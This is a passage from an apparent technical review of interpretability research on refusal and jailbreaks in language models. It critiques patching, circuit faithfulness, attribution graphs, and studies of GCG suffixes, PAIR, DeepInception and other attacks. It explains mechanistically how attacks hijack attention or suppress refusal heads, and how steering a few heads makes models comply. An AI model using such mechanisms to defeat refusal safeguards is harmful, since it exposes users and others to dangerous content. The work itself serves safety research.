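Patching a run with x = 1 from a run with x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because the direction combines h₁ with h₂, the patch writes the runs' difference in h₁, which doesn't normally affect the output, into h₂, which does. This can make it look as if the patch has found where the network keeps its input. Similarly, patching along a direction could restore refusal even if that direction plays no part in the model's normal refusals.

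This is most likely when researchers search for a direction by its effect on the output, and when they search inside an MLP. An MLP's hidden layer is wider than the residual stream it writes to, so in GPT-2 Small at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues therefore split a direction into the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero and the part that affects the output, and patch along the second part alone. They tested this on their two-name task by measuring how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other name.

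| What they patched | Reduction in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| A direction inside one MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP passes on | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components can read | 127.5% |

Removing the part that the model ignores eliminated most of the effect of the direction inside the MLP, but very little of the effect of the direction in the residual stream. Patching the entire MLP shifted the output slightly toward the correct name.

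Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such cases illusions. They argue that the natural differences between runs will usually lie partly along directions that the next matrix ignores, so the test can reject good explanations. Their counterexample is h₃ in the small network. Removing the ignored part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along that direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

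However, this calculation leaves the new direction with a length of about 0.45, and the patching formula requires a length of one. Patching with the rescaled direction gives 5, the full effect. A footnote says rescaling would make the shortfall larger, but here it removes the shortfall. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same one. The small network therefore shows neither that the test rejects good directions nor that it catches bad ones. The evidence for the test comes from GPT-2.

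Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about measurement. Patching the MLP direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of the predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a partial shift can matter because three components with effects of this size would together change the prediction. Wu and colleagues also show that a ratio can make a small effect look large. If a patch lowers the probability of one of two answers from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes half of that answer's lead in log-odds, yet the model behaves as before. Recovery can mislead in the same way when an attack barely changes the logit difference, so it should be reported alongside the raw values.

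Both groups agree that this MLP plays little part in carrying the information in question. In jailbreak experiments, patching the whole component is a useful check on any direction found inside it, and it takes little compute. Difference-in-means refusal directions are less prone to the problem because they lie in the residual stream and come from averages. Wollschläger and colleagues' directions also lie in the residual stream, but they were found by searching for directions that change the model's answers, so there is more reason to check them.

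### Choosing and testing on different prompts

Interventions usually start with a search over many layers, heads and strengths, so chance findings are a problem here too. If none of 336 heads affected refusal and an experimenter accepted anything significant at the 5% level, about 17 heads would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon, because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of places examined. The paper describes the same mistake made deliberately with a language model with random weights, where some internal measurements seemed to track whether a film review was positive.

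It suggests running the same analysis on a randomised network as a control. This suits probes better than refusal experiments, because a fully randomised model can't refuse anything. For interventions, the more useful precaution is to choose the component, layer and strength on one set of prompts and test them on another. Wu and colleagues criticise one of Makelov and colleagues' other experiments for fitting a direction to a single pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Many directions would produce the desired answer for just one pair.

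Kwon measured the 48% for the harm direction on prompts that overlapped with those he had used to choose the layer. He then recomputed the direction from 200 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others that he had not used to compute the direction or choose the layer. It restored refusal in 42% of them, against 13% for random directions, so most of the effect remained. For the 74% result, he also used separate requests, 260 to compute the shift and 100 to test it. But all of these requests came from AdvBench, and his harm probe had done much worse on harmful requests with different wording. A test on another benchmark would show whether the interventions also depend on wording.

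## Finding a refusal or jailbreak circuit and testing it as a whole

Patching a single head or direction can show that it affects whether the model refuses. To show that a set of components forms a circuit, an experimenter has to remove everything outside the set and check whether the model still refuses, or still complies under attack.

### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts from a graph of the model whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. An edge runs from each component to every later one that can receive its output through the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, an old model with 12 layers of 12 heads, has about 32,500 edges, estimated from the shares of edges reported in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026).

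The experimenter then needs pairs of prompts, such as the burglary request and a harmless request with the same wording, and a measure such as the logit difference. The most direct method, ACDC, patches one edge at a time. It gives the receiving component the value that the sending component had on the harmless prompt, and deletes the edge if the measure changes by less than a set threshold. This takes at least one run of the model per edge, and the result depends on the threshold.

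Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates all the effects from gradients:

score(u → v) ≈ (u′ − u) · ∂LD/∂(input of v)

Here u is the sender's output on the original prompt and u′ is its output on the other prompt. The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly between u and u′, so it can miss important edges. Suppose an MLP neuron adds a fixed amount to refusal whenever its input is above 3, and patching an edge lowers that input from 5 to 0. Patching would remove the neuron's contribution, but the gradient at 5 is zero, so the estimate would give the edge a score of zero. To catch such cases, a variant averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of this variant has the best average performance on a benchmark of circuit discovery methods.

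Other methods use gradient descent to learn an on/off switch for every edge, with a penalty on the number of edges left on. Whatever the method, the experimenter gets a small subgraph and then runs the model with all other edges ablated.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when everything else is ablated. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, so that removing the circuit leaves the rest unable to do it. It is minimal if no part can be removed without loss.

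Backup components can make it impossible to meet all three conditions. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to make the model refuse:

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | No, B still produces refusal | Yes |
| B alone | Yes | No, A still produces refusal | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No, either can go |

A researcher who checked only faithfulness and minimality could publish A as the refusal circuit, and another could publish B.

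Faithfulness scores also depend on what replaces the ablated parts. Suppose the contributions of three components sum to the plain burglary request's logit difference of +3.2, and the proposed circuit is head A alone. The table gives each component's contribution and three possible replacements for it.

| | Plain request | Zero | Value on a harmless request | Average over general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
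| Head A | +4.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Head B | +1.2 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MLP | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Logit difference, all replaced | | 0 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Logit difference, all but A replaced | | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Faithfulness of A | | 125% | 80% | 100% |

Faithfulness measures how much of the gap between the fully ablated model and the whole model the circuit closes, using the formula Cheng and colleagues applied to steering. When the replacement values come from the harmless request, faithfulness is (2.2 + 1.8) / (3.2 + 1.8), or 80%. The MLP reduces refusal by the same amount on both requests. Setting its output to zero removes that reduction, so the circuit appears to refuse more strongly than the whole model. Replacing the output with its value on a harmless request keeps the reduction, so the experiment tests only what differs between the two requests.

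The same thing happens with real circuits. The best-known one, in GPT-2 Small, completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested it again and found a median recovery well over 100% when ablating edges instead of whole components at specific token positions. Replacing activations with values from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The paper warns that other ablation choices might have led the discoverers to a different circuit and a different account of the algorithm.

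Researchers testing a circuit must also choose which edges to leave active. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, even edges that the search discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. If a refusal circuit described as "ten heads" is tested this way, most of its score could come from connections that are not in the published diagram.

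### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. For equivalence, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half the prompts (they allowed 40–60%). For independence, the model's score with the circuit removed should not help predict the full model's score. For minimality, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from those paths. They then looked for edges in the original circuit whose removal had no greater effect.

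They tested two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a code comment | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
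| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small, while the other discovered circuits came from toy models. The GPT-2 circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% as many edges as the whole model. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the edges of the later-year circuit and a fifth of the name circuit's with little effect on faithfulness, so both circuits were larger than necessary.

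A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't show a difference, so a bad circuit could pass if too few prompts are used. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

When they removed components by replacing their activations with those from an altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This can happen because replacing every activation gives the model's normal output on the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit's activations mixes activations from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. A large drop in attack success after removing a "jailbreak circuit" could therefore come partly from this mixing.

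### Whether a circuit is the only one

Even a circuit that passes every test might be one of many that would. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on. It contained 85 circuits that did this perfectly, and each had on average 535.8 valid interpretations in terms of logic gates. Training networks on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, so models that perform many tasks may be less ambiguous, but the reduction levelled off after four tasks.

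Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 itself. They trained switches to find one circuit for the two-name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, though this is about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that one model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task in normal operation. It shows only that several subgraphs can each do the task alone. They set everything outside each circuit to zero, which never happens in normal use, so the search could have found subgraphs that work only under that condition. Their completeness test also gives reason for doubt. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model chose the right name 46% of the time, slightly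 below chance, even though it still contained over 90% of the second circuit's edges. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the other active edges outweigh its effect on the output. In both cases, near-chance accuracy after removing a circuit doesn't show that the circuit was the only one available.

Bayat Makou and colleagues got a milder result without penalising overlap. They extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models for a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on the same kind of token. But edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference,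 they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

But some differences do matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on one variant was only 39% faithful on another variant, whose own circuit was 93% faithful. So if researchers find different circuits for a roleplay attack and a suffix attack, they have to test each circuit on the other attack, because the diagrams alone don't show whether the mechanisms differ.

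### Attempts on refusal and jailbreaks

Early work on Llama-2-7B-chat found attention heads that contribute to refusal, but not a complete circuit. The experimenters used requests of the form "Tell me how to make" followed by a harmful or harmless object, and copied activations from harmful requests into runs on harmless ones. Six heads at one template token stood out. When the experimenters patched all six during a request for a pie recipe, the model offered to help, warned against illegal ingredients, and began listing ordinary ones. It refused outright only when they doubled the heads' output. They said these results didn't give a full picture of a refusal circuit, and they didn't test whether the six heads could produce refusal with the rest of the model ablated. Arditi and colleagues later explained refusal using a direction in activation space and the heads that write to it, but they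 didn't test a complete circuit either.

Cheng and colleagues' steering circuits come closer to a jailbreak circuit tested as a whole, because they passed a faithfulness test over whole answers. But those circuits carry the effect of an added steering vector, and a jailbreak prompt may work through different circuits.

In the 2025 workshop paper *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues looked for the circuits in Llama-2-7B-chat that produce agreeable openings in response to jailbreak prompts. They used edge attribution patching and a method that learns which parts of the model to keep. Ablating these circuits while the model chose its first token cut attack success by up to 80%.

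This result is good evidence that the model used something in those circuits to comply, provided that ablating random circuits of the same size has much less effect and that the model refuses instead of writing nonsense. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks in particular, because a circuit that produces agreeable openings may also produce them for harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. Ablating it would then stop the model from agreeing to anything. Measuring how often the ablated model still answers harmless requests would show whether this happens. The result also fits all three theories of jailbreaks, since a model needs some way to begin a compliant answer whether the attack weakened refusal, disconnected it or outweighed it.

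### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units that do many things at once. An attribution graph uses finer ones, the features of sparse autoencoders or of transcoders (similar networks that learn to reproduce what an MLP does), and it describes the computation for a single prompt. If feature i is active at strength aᵢ and feature j in a later layer receives input uⱼ, the edge between them has the weight:

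wᵢⱼ = aᵢ · ∂uⱼ/∂aᵢ

In an attribution graph, the weight of the edge from node i to node j estimates how much of j's input comes from i. Since features never reproduce the model exactly, researchers usually add error nodes to represent what the features miss. Anthropic has used such graphs to trace a jailbreak in one of its models.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, built graphs for 30 pairs of prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat. Each pair had an ordinary request, such as one for a cake recipe, and an attack. Only four attacks succeeded, and all four led from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Wagle and colleagues generated ten tokens per answer, and one of the four answers counted as successes opens by describing the model as responsible and ethical, which could easily be the start of a refusal.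 They say the answer continues with technical content.

They compared the graphs in four ways and found that one measure, path rerouting, correlated with attack success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). To compute it, they multiplied the edge weights along each of the 20 strongest paths in the ordinary prompt's graph and calculated how much each product changed under attack:

R = |A(attack) − A(ordinary)| / A(ordinary)

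Despite its name, R can be large even when the route stays the same. Every edge weight includes the activation of the feature the edge starts from, so small increases in activation multiply along a path. If the starting feature of each edge on a five-edge path became 20% more active and nothing else changed, R would be 1.2⁵ − 1 = 1.49, the same as the highest value among the four successful attacks.

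The statistics are also fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.189 to 0.722, and Wagle and colleagues say that no other measure's interval excludes zero. In their table, however, the intervals for two other measures also exclude zero, even though the p-values for those measures are 0.264 and 0.503. With only four successful attacks, the intervals seem too narrow to rely on. The strongest pattern appears among 11 attacks that tried to bridge two topics, where the four successes had the four highest values of R. This would happen by chance once in 330 times, but they chose the subset after seeing the results.

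They conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass safety features rather than suppress them, partly because the number of suppressed features didn't correlate with success. That number can't test the suppression theory, because it counts only features that were active on an ordinary request and weaker under attack. An ordinary request, such as one for a cake recipe, gives the model nothing to refuse. The attack should have been compared with the harmful request in plain form. The graphs also connect features only at the same token position, so they omit the attention step, where Arditi and colleagues saw an adversarial suffix shift attention heads away from the request.

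Wagle and colleagues then took the three features that had grown most in each successful attack, compared with the ordinary prompt, and set them to zero. The model still did not refuse in any of the four cases. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that targeted interventions improve robustness, while the introduction correctly describes them as failures. The abstract also says that the experiments cover several models, but all the attacks were on Llama-2-7B-chat.

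The paper attributes the failures to attacks spreading their effect over many features, so that removing three isn't enough. On average, the three accounted for about 15% of the new activation. But one successful attack had only three new features in total, so the intervention apparently removed all of them and the attack still worked. For that attack, it seems more likely that the features did little to cause compliance, or that the cause lay in layers the graph didn't cover (the main graphs cover layers 0 to 5 of 32).

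A larger sample in the appendix, with 500 more pairs and 42 successful attacks, doesn't help because R was exactly zero for every pair. The harmless and attack prompts were about unrelated topics, so their graphs shared no paths to compare. Wagle and colleagues rightly treat this as a limit of the measure and not as evidence against rerouting. But it also means R depends on which harmless prompt the experimenter pairs with an attack, so it can't be a property of the attack alone.

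When they extended the original 30 graphs to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the new values of R were unrelated to the old ones (r = −0.059). They attribute this to poor transcoders in some of the added layers, but the original graphs also had poor transcoders. The layer 3 transcoder explained 21% of the variance in what it was meant to reproduce, and the layer 5 transcoder explained 44%. The graphs reproduce the model's output almost perfectly only because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders got wrong. In a test on ten samples, the KL divergence from the real model was 0.0014 with the error nodes and 46.96 without them.

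### How stable the graphs are

Even with better features, an attribution graph can wrongly predict the effect of removing one. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines a common kind of autoencoder that scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 5, 4 and 3.9. If an experimenter removes a feature in the previous layer and this lowers the second score to 3.8, the second feature is set to zero and the third becomes active at 3.9. A standard attribution graph includes only the features that were active before the removal, so it predicts a small drop in the second feature and leaves out the third.

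In five pairs of public autoencoders for three small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the resulting change. Autoencoders that keep every positive score had much smaller errors. Wagle and colleagues' transcoders are probably closer to this kind, though their method also uses cutoffs to decide which features and edges to include.

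The selection also depends on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. Li tried to rewrite one autoencoder pair's graph in terms of the features from another training run. Using all the features from the second run recovered 85% of the graph (measured by squared weights), but using only the selected ones recovered 47%. Most of this loss came from excluding features slightly below the cutoff. Two teams could therefore draw quite different graphs of the same model answering the same prompt without either making a mistake.

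Li's correction predicts how every score will change and then selects the top k again. For one autoencoder pair, this cut the median error in predicting feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, the corrected graph was worse than the standard graph at predicting the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. Its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The test held fixed the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, but in the real model, changes in that part cancel some of the jump between features.

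A graph can thus correctly show which features change but still give a wrong prediction of what the model will do. When a jailbreak experiment involves only a handful of features, removing them and running the model again is safer than relying on the graph. This was also faster in Li's timings, taking 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-centre GPU, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the corrected graph.

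## Testing the theory that attacks weaken the refusal signal

The suppression theory predicts that a successful attack lowers the refusal signal, and that restoring the signal to the level it has for the plain request brings refusal back. Researchers have tested the first prediction much more often than the second.

The usual evidence for the first prediction is a suffix experiment by Arditi and colleagues. An optimised suffix lowered the refusal signal and drew the attention of the eight leading heads away from the request. Heads chosen for scoring highest in one condition tend to score lower in others, so some fall in their output was expected. The experiment controlled for this with a random suffix, which left the same heads' output strong.

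Arditi and colleagues tested only one small model and one suffix, which they chose because it worked on many requests. They call the analysis preliminary. They also cite an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate signals.

### Cutting the route from the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied many more suffixes in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They used GCG, the standard search method, to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, optimising each against a single harmful request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

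Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and, in every layer, stopped the template tokens before the answer from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, but this was close to guaranteed. The suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the states there. Template tokens that can't attend to the suffix therefore receive almost the same input as they would after the plain request, except that they sit about 20 positions later. If the model refuses the plain request, it will very probably begin to refuse here too.

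In a second, more informative version of the test, Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the answer to begin agreeably and kept the block in place. The answer tokens could still attend directly to the suffix, but for most suffixes the block made more than 60% of the attacks fail. The information that the template tokens get from the suffix therefore affects more than the first word of the answer.

They also ran the test in the other direction, with 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request, one with a suffix that failed and one with a suffix that worked. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, the model complied in most cases. The first token of the answer was again guaranteed to match the successful run. The template tokens start from the same vectors in both runs, so copying every attention output at those positions also reproduces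 the MLP outputs and the successful run's states. The more informative result is that compliance usually lasted for the whole answer, even though later tokens could attend to the failed prompt.

To measure how far a suffix takes over, they split the attention output at the last template token into parts according to the tokens each part came from. If o is the whole output in one layer and o(S) is the part from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is:

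D = (o(S) · o) / (o · o)

Suppose the whole output is (4, 0), and the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 25%. In the upper half of Gemma's layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, including handwritten instructions to comply. The request's dominance fell sharply in successful attacks.

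Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes in Gemma and 0.62 across 100 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, each measured at the layer where the correlation was strongest. The trend held even among attacks that the model refused, so dominance doesn't just reflect whether an attack succeeded. Given this correlation, Arditi and colleagues' suffix, chosen because it worked on many requests, probably shows an unusually strong attention shift.

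Dominance measures how much of the output comes from the suffix, but not whether that output lowers refusal. In the example, the suffix could supply 75% of the output without changing the refusal projection. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open how their finding relates to the directions other researchers have found, and what the MLPs do. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some evidence for a link, reporting that certain suffix tokens affect refusal features in a similar way to clamping harm features (holding them at a fixed value). The study used suffixes from a published collection because GCG didn't work on either of its two models.

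Ben-Tov and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to the missing restoration test. They took the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, selected the 1% with the highest attention weights, and cut each to a tenth of its size. The method doesn't require knowing where the suffix is. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma, 16% in Qwen and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two points.

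They did not give the lost attention back to the request. The heads copied no more from the request as a direct result, although its share of the total output rose. This suggests that the suffix adds something of its own, beyond drawing attention away. (Later layers may also have turned back to the request once the suffix's influence fell.)

Almost any disturbance might have lowered the success rate, because optimised suffixes are fragile and the 60% starting rate comes from a set of prompts built so that 60% of them succeeded. The results compare damped runs only with undamped ones, and damping a random 1% of the contributions would have been a useful control. The experiment also didn't track the refusal signal, so the damping may have let that signal recover, as the suppression theory predicts, or removed a push toward agreement, as the continuation theory predicts.

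### Seven attacks on five models

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of attacks, applying seven methods to five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. The researchers first trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then found the vocabulary tokens furthest along the probe directions. In Llama-2-7B these were "Sorry" at one end and "Sure" at the other. The researchers then used direct logit attribution with these two tokens to score each attention head and MLP.

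One head in Llama-2-7B stood out for promoting refusal on harmful requests, and another for promoting agreement on harmless ones. Both are in the later layers, where direct attribution tends to find important components.

The table shows both heads' activity in Llama-2-7B, scaled so that the refusal head's level is 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head's level is 1 on harmless requests.

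| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| CodeChameleon (request encoded in a coding task) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (request rewritten inside another task) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
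| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues conclude that every attack suppresses the refusal component and strengthens the agreement component, but their numbers don't support the first half. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength in this model. Across all 35 combinations of attack and model, the head kept more than 85% of its plain-request level in 13. (The text also says that DeepInception took the refusal head from 1.0 to 0.9997 and calls this complete suppression. The paper's table has 0.0997, so this is evidently a misprint.)

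The same percentage drop can bring the refusal head closer to its harmless level in one model than in another. In Llama-3-8B the head is at 0.56 on harmless requests, so a fall from 1 to 0.85 covers about a third of the distance to that level. In Llama-2-7B the same fall would cover only about a seventh.

In the PAIR example that He and colleagues decode layer by layer, refusing words rank highest through the last layer, so the model was about to refuse at the point where they measured. The suppression theory predicts a full-strength refusal head in that case, which may explain why PAIR's refusal head was intact. The GCG example is harder for the theory to explain. Refusing and agreeing words both scored highly, and the agreeing words ranked higher in the last few layers. The continuation theory predicts an intact refusal head and a much more active agreement head.

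Suffixes may still suppress the refusal signal, because this head writes only part of it. Arditi and colleagues measured the sum of everything written along the refusal direction, and other heads in Llama-2-7B may have written less under GCG while this one didn't change. However, the table is evidence against the claim that every attack works by weakening the same component.

He and colleagues also report that attacks with larger effects on the two heads looked safer to the probe, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Leaving out constants, they define the effect on the heads as:

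shift = agreement head − refusal head

An attack that raises the agreement head's score by 0.9 gets the same shift as one that lowers the refusal head's score by 0.9, so the correlation can't show which change matters. Some of the correlation is also built in, because the tokens used to find and score the heads came from the probe's direction.

More unusually, the paper also tracks the heads as the model generates its answer. Some attacked prompts got a direct answer, while others got a refusal followed by the harmful content. For the same shift in the two heads, the probe scored the prompts that first got a refusal as less safe. In a DeepInception example, the refusal head's activity stayed low throughout. In an AutoDAN example, it was high during the opening refusal and then fell, and the model went on to help.

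He and colleagues interpret this fall as the refusal signal weakening during the answer. But they also describe the same head as strongly active only in the early stages of an ordinary refusal. The fall can't explain compliance if it also happens when the model refuses throughout. The head may simply promote words like "Sorry", which don't need repeating once the model has apologised. To show that the fall matters, an experimenter would have to hold the head's activity at its early level and see whether the model kept refusing. *JailbreakScope* doesn't change a head in this way in any of its main experiments.

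### Tracing refusal back to early heads

Yin and colleagues did intervene on attention heads, and they looked much earlier in the network. They computed a refusal direction a little before the halfway point of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, then traced back to find which earlier parts of the model contribute to it.

This relies on a fact about linear maps. If a component turns its input x into y = Wx, then:

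y · r = x · (Wᵀr)

So the output's projection on r equals the input's projection on another direction, Wᵀr. Suppose a component turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, 0). If r, the refusal direction, is (1, 0), then Wᵀr is (0, 1), and the second number of the input determines the output's projection on r. For fixed attention weights, a head acts linearly on the information it copies, apart from normalisation. Yin and colleagues could therefore carry the direction back through each head's matrices, add up the results for a layer, and repeat this for the layer below.

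As printed, though, the algorithm omits the residual stream's direct path. A layer adds its heads' output to its input, so the direction one layer down should be r plus the heads' terms, but the algorithm keeps only the heads' terms. A first-layer head can write along the refusal direction directly into the stream, where a middle layer can read it, but the algorithm does not count this contribution. It scores the head by a direction traced back through the heads of every layer in between. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm also ignores the MLPs. In the earliest layers, the traced direction may therefore have little to do with what the heads contribute to refusal.

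The next step was to see how each head behaves on different prompts. From about 10,000 attacked prompts, Yin and colleagues kept only those where the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked one. They scored each head at the end of the prompt by its output along its own traced direction, and compared the scores for harmless, harmful and attacked requests by how much the distributions overlap:

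overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap between two distributions ranges from 0, when they are completely separate, to 1, when they are identical. The researchers considered only heads that separated harmful from harmless requests, with an overlap below 0.5. They classed a head as stable if its scores for harmful and attacked requests overlapped by more than 0.5. Otherwise, they classed it by whether the attack lowered or raised its average score.

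| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of refused and answered requests | 176 | 378 | 40 |
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 | 1,728 |
| Stable under attack | 80 | 43 | 200 |
| Suppressed by attacks | 21 | 20 | 62 |
| Strengthened by attacks | 17 | 19 | 83 |
| Compliance after acting on 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% | About 7% |
| Compliance after acting on all suppressed heads | 99.5% | 83.7% | About 98% |
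| Compliance after acting on as many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% | Not reported |

In the two smaller models, most suppressed heads are in the first four layers and most strengthened heads are in the middle layers. The exact numbers depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3-8B, the number of suppressed heads rises from 7 to 45 between cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6, a range over which Yin and colleagues call the sorting stable.

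They sorted the heads using only successful attacks. The many attacked prompts that the models refused would make a useful comparison. If those prompts lowered the activity of the same heads just as much, the drop couldn't explain why the other attacks succeeded.

### How much of the eight-head result is built in

For the intervention, Yin and colleagues gave the models plain harmful requests, with no attack, and subtracted a multiple of the traced direction v from each chosen head's output o:

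o′ = o − αv

Subtracting αv from a head's output o lowers its score, o · v, by exactly α‖v‖², whatever the head was doing. The researchers chose heads for their behaviour along v and then pushed them down along v. If the traced direction contributes even roughly to refusal, this should reduce refusal, so a reduction does not by itself show that attacks work by weakening the refusal signal.

The method did not guarantee that so few heads would be enough, or that random heads would have so little effect. The two random-head figures are for 21 and 20 heads, so the eight-head results beat a control with more than twice as many. A better control would use random heads from the same layers and change them by the same amount. The traced directions differ in length, so the same α changes some heads more than others. Yin and colleagues also added the suppressed heads in order from the first layer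 up, so the first eight were among the earliest, where a change can spread through nearly the whole network.

In Llama-3-70B, acting on eight heads barely raised the share of requests that succeeded above the roughly 6% that succeeded without any intervention. Acting on about 40 heads raised it to 97%, on a test of 50 requests. Those 40 or so heads were 2.3% of the heads examined, close to the smaller model's 1.9%, so the number eight has no special meaning.

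The intervention may also have affected more than refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked Llama-3-8B how to evade a screening tool. With four heads changed, the model explained how to use the tool instead. That looks more like a misread request than a disabled refusal, and a judge might count it as either. Yin and colleagues say that the models' answers stay coherent and on topic, but they leave tests of general ability for future work.

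They claim only that suppressing these heads is sufficient for compliance, not that real attacks depend on it. A stronger test would run a real attack, restore the suppressed heads to their values on the paired plain request, and check whether the model refuses. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this test, although the paired prompts would supply the values. It would also need the control that undid Kwon's result, which inserts values from a harmless request. If refusal returned only with values from harmful requests, the suppression theory would have passed its most important test. If refusal didn't return, the attacks must also work in some other way.

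Setting each head to the value it has under attack could also make the existing experiment more realistic. Yin and colleagues chose α by trial, looking for a strength that had an effect without making the text unstable, so their intervention may change those heads more than any attack does.

### Why the heads fall

Yin and colleagues traced the fall to the tokens that the attack adds. They divided each head's standardised score among the prompt's tokens in proportion to attention:

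contribution of token k = aₖ (vₖ − μ) / σ

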